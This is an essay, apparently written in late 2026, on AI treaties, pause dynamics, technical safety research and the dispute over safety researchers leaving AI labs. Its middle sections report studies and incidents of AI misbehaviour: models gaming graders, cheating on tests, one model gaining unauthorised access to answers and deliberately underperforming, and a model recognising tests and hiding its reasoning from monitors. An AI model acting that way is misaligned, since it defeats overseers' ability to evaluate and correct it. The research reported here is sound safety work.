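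Britain would not be alone in asking for more. In November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact that would include human oversight and safety by design. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block anything stronger than another set of principles. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's aims with Trump's priority of winning the race against China. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart.

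The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. The panel could give governments a shared account of the risks, as the UN's climate panel does, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can limit what anyone builds. China has generally supported a larger role for the UN and in 2025 proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI.

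### The lead and the lag

The usual argument against expecting a treaty is that the leading country won't give up its lead and the country behind won't agree to stay there. Trump made the first half of this argument after the September summit, when he said America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead of China by at least a year, possibly two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought China wanted to stop American progress because China was losing.

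China has objected to nuclear arms control that would keep it behind. In 2020, when the first Trump administration wanted China to join arms control talks with Russia, a Chinese official said it would gladly take part if America first cut its arsenal to China's level. Countries that were behind also objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets five countries keep their weapons while the others promise not to acquire any. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* recalls. China did not join until 1992.

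Countries that are behind sometimes accept a freeze, but it may not last. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleship for every five that America and Britain each had. Many Japanese officers considered this humiliating, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

A one-sided pause might be less dangerous for the leader than Trump's argument suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Each month it gains about a tenth of the gap between them by learning, so these gains shrink as it gets closer. Gan assumes the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from learning. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

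If both countries paused, the gap would stay the same, but each would keep acquiring chips. A country that secretly resumed research would then advance faster than it could have when the pause began, leaving the other less time to notice and respond. Gan puts the follower's catch-up time at 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months two years later. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating requires more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring would cost one of the countries more than the pause is worth to it, and the agreement could no longer last.

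| Conditions | How long both countries would keep pausing |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would never start |

The AI Futures Project wants a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, and none of these cases lasts nearly that long. The figures are illustrative, because Gan had to assume how much each government values winning and how dangerous AI is. But the mechanism seems sound, and it suggests that the time available to respond would shrink much more slowly, or not at all, if the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips.

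### When shared danger is enough

The main reply to the lead-and-lag argument is that a government gains nothing by winning a race to a system it can't control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how bad losing control would have to be for a moratorium to serve each country's own interests. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

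In a simplified version of the argument, two evenly matched countries have a pact to hold back, and each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely. Winning is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophic loss of control is worth −*C*. Keeping the pact is then worth 0.5. A country that breaks it has an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Cheating is the better choice only if *C* is below about 2.3. A government that considers catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good should therefore keep the pact, if it trusts its rival to do the same.

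The result depends heavily on the 15% risk. If a government thought the risk was only 1%, cheating would be worth 0.99 − 0.01*C*, and *C* would have to be above 49 to deter it. A president who considers the technology almost completely good probably thinks the risk is low. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are changing, citing expert statements and opinion polls, but the beliefs of a few leaders matter most.

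Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader would pause and the follower would race, because the follower sees a small chance of overtaking a careful rival. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. Gan finds that the closer the rival, the less time there is to respond to cheating. Both models suggest that America should try to make a deal while it is clearly ahead. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that Washington can't keep computing power from China forever. But if China expects to catch up, it has a reason to wait for better terms.

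### Smaller deals and early monitoring

The leader could offer the follower something in return. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and later helped to pay for their new equipment. The NPT promised its members help with nuclear power. America could offer China chips for ordinary uses if inspectors could check how they were used. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would keep restricting sales of its advanced chips, so it isn't offering this bargain for now.

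A limited deal can also grow. The Montreal Protocol at first required only that CFC production fall by half. Members strengthened it as substitutes improved, and it now covers nearly 100 chemicals. The incident channel could lead to shared definitions of a dangerous system, and those could lead to limits. But the nuclear hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't stop the Soviet arsenal from growing roughly tenfold by 1986. A small deal can also let politicians claim to have dealt with a problem.

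Governments can start building the means to verify a pause even if they don't want one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that tracking all AI chips now would make a secret data centre much less likely later. It also suggests an early agreement not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines, where they would be hard to inspect or attack. These steps cost much less than a pause, and a government could support them just to learn what its rival was doing. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause by more than a year.

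Nuclear history offers some support for this. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, mainly to promote nuclear power, and it was already inspecting reactors when the NPT took effect in 1970 and required inspections. But the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell them from earthquakes, and countries went on to carry out hundreds more tests underground. If inspectors can detect only large training runs when governments want an AI treaty, the treaty will probably restrict only those.

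## Technical safety work as the alternative, and the dispute over leaving the labs

An AI company can do technical safety work without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals. If it succeeded, people could have more capable models without the danger, and nobody would need to slow down. That hope has led many researchers who fear AI to work inside the companies that build it. In the autumn of 2026, others who shared their fears urged them to leave.

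### How research could make fast progress safe

The most direct approach is to train models better. Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki separates two aims of such training. Goal alignment means a model correctly carries out its instructions. Value alignment means it keeps to principles compatible with human interests, even in new, ambiguous or hostile situations. Pachocki thinks current methods can produce good behaviour in familiar conditions but don't guarantee it elsewhere.

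Researchers can also assume that training will sometimes fail and look for models with hidden aims. The easiest method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. They can also study the activity inside its network, or change the information it treats as true and see whether it behaves differently. Companies also test each finished model and can refuse to release one that fails.

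Many researchers hope that AI will eventually do most technical safety work. A company with thousands of capable agents could use them to find flaws in its training methods. If AI sped up safety research as much as it sped up everything else, safety would at least not fall further behind.

### Learning to satisfy the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores what a model does. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

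*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its developers or its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise. If the model follows its developers, the second copy should break the promise more often. If it follows the grader, the first copy should. The researchers used training instead of describing the grader in the instructions because a model might disbelieve the instructions or suspect a test.

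They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in one training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. A separate experiment used copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests. Cheating raised the average shift towards what the model believed the grader rewarded from 33 points to 86.

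o3 is an old model by now, and the public never used these versions. The trend was also uneven across the coding tests. But the result is bad news for anyone who expects safety training to fix the problem later. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will get full marks in safety training too, which leaves the training nothing to correct. It might then behave well only where it expects a grader.

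Reading the model's reasoning helps only up to a point. In tests designed to reveal this behaviour, two o3 versions acted on the grader's presumed wishes in 39–42% of cases but wrote about the grader in only 30–32%. Højmark and colleagues also mention an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

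### Tests that a model can recognise

OpenAI's tests of Astra had a related problem. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, around half the time, the model could tell it was being tested. When it learned that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

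Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half its tests, testers will see it misbehave in 5% of them, which is enough to cause alarm. If its successor recognises 95% of its tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5%, although the successor is just as dangerous in use.

Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by copying real work. This should help for a while, but a more capable model may be better at spotting the remaining differences. Højmark and colleagues found that some models inferred the experiment was about graders and then gave the answer they judged would look best.

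### When a failed test stops a release

Safety tests can slow a company down. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards for alignment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

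GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited two months at most. The effect on the frontier may have been even smaller, because a company can keep using a model internally after cancelling its release. Even so, OpenAI gave up a finished product without any law or treaty requiring it to, and in November it said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

How much a safety test protects the public depends on what the company does when a model fails it. Suppose half of a company's candidate models have dangerous aims, and its test catches 80% of those while passing every safe one. Out of 100 candidates, 50 safe and 10 dangerous ones pass, so about 17% of released models are dangerous, down from 50% without a test. But engineers under pressure may train the next candidates until they pass, and some will learn to pass without becoming safer. If the test then catches only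 20% of the dangerous models, 40 of them pass, and about 44% of released models are dangerous.

Competition can also weaken the standard. Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI has stated in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A test protects people more reliably when rivals have to pass it too, which again requires an agreement or a law.

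### Whether safety research can keep up

Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until the industry has shared safety standards, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. He wants further scaling to depend on evidence that it is safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, took this to mean that OpenAI would hold back alone if necessary, though it couldn't solve the wider problem alone.

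Pachocki leads research at a company that profits from scaling, so his doubts deserve some weight. Evan Hubinger was blunter. Axios reported that he admitted Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence and said it was "not clearly on track".

In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz complains that the companies lack a plan and hope to fix the practical faults of current models, then have those models work out the rest. He considers alignment one of the worst tasks to hand over to an AI, because the systems it helped align would inherit and amplify its mistakes. He also thinks the companies fear they are moving too fast to manage even the first step. In *AI #194*, he reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which is some evidence that AI is not yet well suited to the job. This could mean that the model is less able at such work or that it doesn't try as hard, which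 would be more worrying.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has a more modest plan, which aims to keep people in control permanently. He would use trustworthy AIs to monitor other AIs and stay far enough ahead of them that misaligned ones could never do catastrophic damage. But Barak thinks the present path leads to a quick loss of control. Although his plan is mostly technical, it would also require a slowdown. Mowshowitz explains in *Being Against Handoverism* that the plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

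Faster safety research may not be enough if capabilities research speeds up too. Suppose that, without AI's help, companies would build a dangerous kind of model in three years and researchers would learn to control it in four, a year too late. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the model arrives after 18 months and researchers can control it after 24, still six months too late. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only one and a half times as fast, because its results are harder to check, researchers can control the model after 32 months, which is 14 months too late.

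Hiring more safety researchers would close only part of the gap, because some of the work has to be done in order, with each experiment depending on the results of the last. The rest can close only if the dangerous model comes later. The staff made much the same case in the July petition. In the text that Mowshowitz reproduced, they asked for "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.

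Delay is useful only if researchers have something worthwhile to study in the meantime, which is why Dario Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. This reasoning favours pausing as late as is safe, but nobody knows exactly when that is.

### Stockpiled chips

Some critics think a pause would only postpone progress. If companies stopped training larger models while factories kept making chips, the chips would pile up, and the first developer to resume could use them all at once. Researchers call this a hardware overhang.

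Training compute has recently grown at least fourfold a year. If that growth continued through a two-year pause, a developer could then begin with a run at least 16 times as large as any before it. If researchers also kept tripling training efficiency each year, that run would have 144 times the effective compute of the largest one before the pause. The whole jump might arrive after a few months of training, whereas without the pause society would have had two years to get used to the models in between.

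However, the jump would only bring AI back to roughly where it would have been anyway, and anyone who had used the two years to make AI safer would still have benefited. Governments could also end a pause in steps. Doubling the permitted compute every three months would spread the 16-fold increase over a year. An agreement that limited the number of chips would leave less to stockpile, but it would also restrict the use of existing models, which run on the same chips.

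Investors might stop paying for chips during a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress is driven by the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably break that momentum and cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress. Only the steady improvement of chips would remain. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, a 16-fold increase would take eight years.

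This objection and the overhang objection can't both be fully right, because nobody would build the stockpile during a deep enough AI winter. wolajacy's underlying fear is that superintelligence would never come, which he considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But an eight-year slump would be temporary, and many supporters of slowing AI would welcome it.

### Late benefits and lost leads

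A delay would also postpone whatever good advanced AI might do. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion. If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths that could have been prevented. Even on that assumption, and without counting future generations, the delay would save more lives in expectation if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points.

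People who put the risk at 10% or more will readily accept that trade if they think research can lower the risk. Someone who puts the whole risk at half a percent should refuse. People would also lose much less by waiting than in this example. Rodriguez notes that they could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and that science and business have barely begun to benefit from those models.

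Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, worries more about who would lead after a pause. He argues that safety work takes money and time, so a company can do it only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused, others would catch up, and everyone would have to take more risks to compete. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

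Racing may well give a careful company influence, but its lead protects people only if it is long enough. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it political influence, but expects the company to have less than a month's lead when it finally wants to stop and work on alignment.

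### Plan A and Plan C

Scott Alexander brought these arguments together in *Against SURA*, an essay from the autumn of 2026. SURA is his label for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In the definition Mowshowitz quotes, supporters of SURA think safety-minded companies must stop whether or not their rivals do. They think employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and even if their company is better than its competitors. They also think countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing. Alexander objects that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

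He calls a global pause Plan A and groups most other strategies under Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes how Plan C would work. The companies that care most about alignment would race to widen their lead. When AI was about to become truly dangerous, they would pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it just before less careful companies caught up.

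Alexander prefers Plan A and supports campaigning for it, but he thinks it will probably fail and that survival would then depend on having people who care about alignment inside the leading companies. He argues that by telling those people to leave, supporters of SURA give up this fallback for a better chance at a pause that may never come.

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and that the world needs a fallback, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if every safety-minded employee left. But he doesn't accept that each departure does harm. He argues that a resignation might help both plans, because alarmed voters and politicians can make companies more careful even without a pause. He adds that although the world should prepare for both plans, one person can reasonably work on only one.

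Alexander also argues that SURA damages Plan A. Mowshowitz disagrees, and Jacob Coxon's resignation supports him, because it drew the attention of the public and Congress to the issue. Later resignations attracted much less notice, so the twentieth might do little for a pause, and the company would still lose someone who cared. Mowshowitz also rejects Alexander's claim that SURA has become the consensus among people worried about AI. He says that even a weak version, which allows for some fallback, is a minority position, and that the full version is rare.

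Safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that one company stop its capabilities research on terms it sets itself, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its example doesn't persuade others to stop. Such a pause would keep safety-minded people inside the company and, at worst, shorten its lead by about the length of the pause. But a company only a month ahead would fall behind if it paused for two months.

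Irving also doubts that a conditional pause is easier to get than one that starts with a single company. A company that stops first needs only to make its own decision. If it has promised to stop only when its rivals do, its executives must judge from ambiguous evidence whether those rivals have stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

### The odds behind the disagreement

Much of this dispute is about probabilities. If *p* is the chance of a global pause, *A* the chance that humanity survives with a pause, and *C* the chance that it survives without one, then the overall chance of survival is *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

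Suppose *p* is 10%, *A* is 95% and *C* is 75%, so the overall chance is 77%. A wave of resignations that raised *p* to 15% would add one percentage point, but it would do more harm than good if it also lowered *C* by more than 1.2 points. If *C* were only 10%, the same resignations would add 4.25 points, and they would do more harm than good only if they lowered *C* by more than five points, half its value. So two people who agree on how resignations affect the odds of a pause could still give a worried researcher opposite advice because they disagree about *C*.

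Alexander's estimates are close to the hopeful case. He puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25%, and the risk under a very good version of Plan C at a little less than half that. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Even six months is optimistic if CA23 is right about Anthropic's lead.

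Mowshowitz is less certain than either of them. He agrees with Alexander that success would mean developers using a series of temporary fixes until AI can take over alignment research. But he sees several ways the risk could exceed 90%. The fixes may not work, or companies may carry them out badly. Humanity might also ruin its future with AI that does exactly what people ask, because nobody has a good plan for what to ask of it.

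Alexander and Mowshowitz also disagree about what language models are like. Alexander thinks models inherit some virtue by learning to imitate people. Mowshowitz strongly objects to this view, which he thinks implies that a model is good until reinforcement learning corrupts it. The o3 experiment partly supports Alexander, since attention to the grader grew during reinforcement learning. But it doesn't show that the model had good values to begin with, and the companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning anyway.

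The choice between these plans also depends on how soon AI could become dangerous. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. Companies have less reason to stop now if Decker is right, but governments have longer to negotiate Plan A. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wrote in November of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194*. If Christiano is right, a treaty will almost certainly come too late, and the research that Plan C depends on might too.

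The same problem would be harder for a country that stopped alone. Habryka said such a country should be willing to risk war if a foreign lab was building superintelligence. Alexander replied that this would matter only in the unlikely case that the American government cared deeply about alignment and China's didn't. Habryka's answer does address rivals who never stop, but it is hardly a peaceful way to slow AI.

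### Who replaces the people who leave

Alexander's case against quitting depends on who fills the vacant jobs. If one applicant in ten is as worried about AI as the people who left, ten resignations will leave a company with about nine fewer worried employees. That loss could be serious for a safety team. When a capabilities researcher leaves, the company also loses scarce skill, which slows it at least until it finds someone equally good.

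The record so far supports both sides. OpenAI's staff helped stop Greg Brockman's $25 million political donation, and they could hardly have done that from outside. But OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers who had been trying to influence it from within, so people who want to stay can still lose their influence. Daniel Kokotajlo has remained influential since leaving OpenAI, and his AI Futures Project has become one of the best-known sources of forecasts and plans for slowing AI.

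A worried employee could instead stay, refuse harmful work and wait to see what the company does. Firing someone for refusing on moral grounds would look bad and might upset colleagues, so a sensible manager would probably give the person a harmless job with no influence, and perhaps wait for a better excuse to fire them. The public can easily verify a resignation but not an employee's quiet refusal to do certain tasks. Someone who refuses alone also lacks the legal protection that two or more employees might have by acting together.

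### Whether it is wrong to help build it

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the odds. A researcher might know that if she quits, someone with the same skills and opinions will take her job the next day. Judged only by its consequences, her resignation would be pointless unless it raised awareness. But she might still think that she personally shouldn't help build something that could kill everyone.

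Mowshowitz mostly takes her side. He doesn't judge actions only by fixed moral rules, but he thinks racing to build superintelligence breaks one, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. Alexander had compared working at an AI company to using its models, since customers also help fund the race. Mowshowitz finds the comparison appalling, because one subscription makes almost no difference, while a researcher's whole job is to build the technology. He allows that a large enough benefit could justify doing some wrong, as long as people admit it is wrong.

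Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the principle behind Plan C, which he thinks is much the same as the one behind cruder calls for America to win the race. In both cases, people decide that AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, and conclude that they should build it first. He points to Alexander's earlier writing in favour of methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, such as honest debate. A head start in AI is just as useful to someone with bad values. If every company that believed itself careful followed Plan C, they would all race.

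Alexander can fairly reply that some companies are more careful than others, and that refusing to act on the difference could leave the least careful one in charge. Facts can partly settle which companies are more careful, but not whether that gives them the right to take the risk for everyone else.

Safety researchers face an extra difficulty because their work can make the race to superintelligence look responsible. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides people worried about AI into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race at all. One commenter on the post suggested that the real choice was whether alignment research was worth doing even if it provided cover for racing. A mass resignation by alignment researchers would remove some of that cover, but perhaps less than they expect. Companies could describe much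 of their ordinary training as safety work, because training a model to follow instructions also makes it useful.

Researchers who stay but would rather everyone stopped, including their own employer, can avoid giving a false impression by saying so openly. Hubinger went some way towards this in September, when he publicly backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic.
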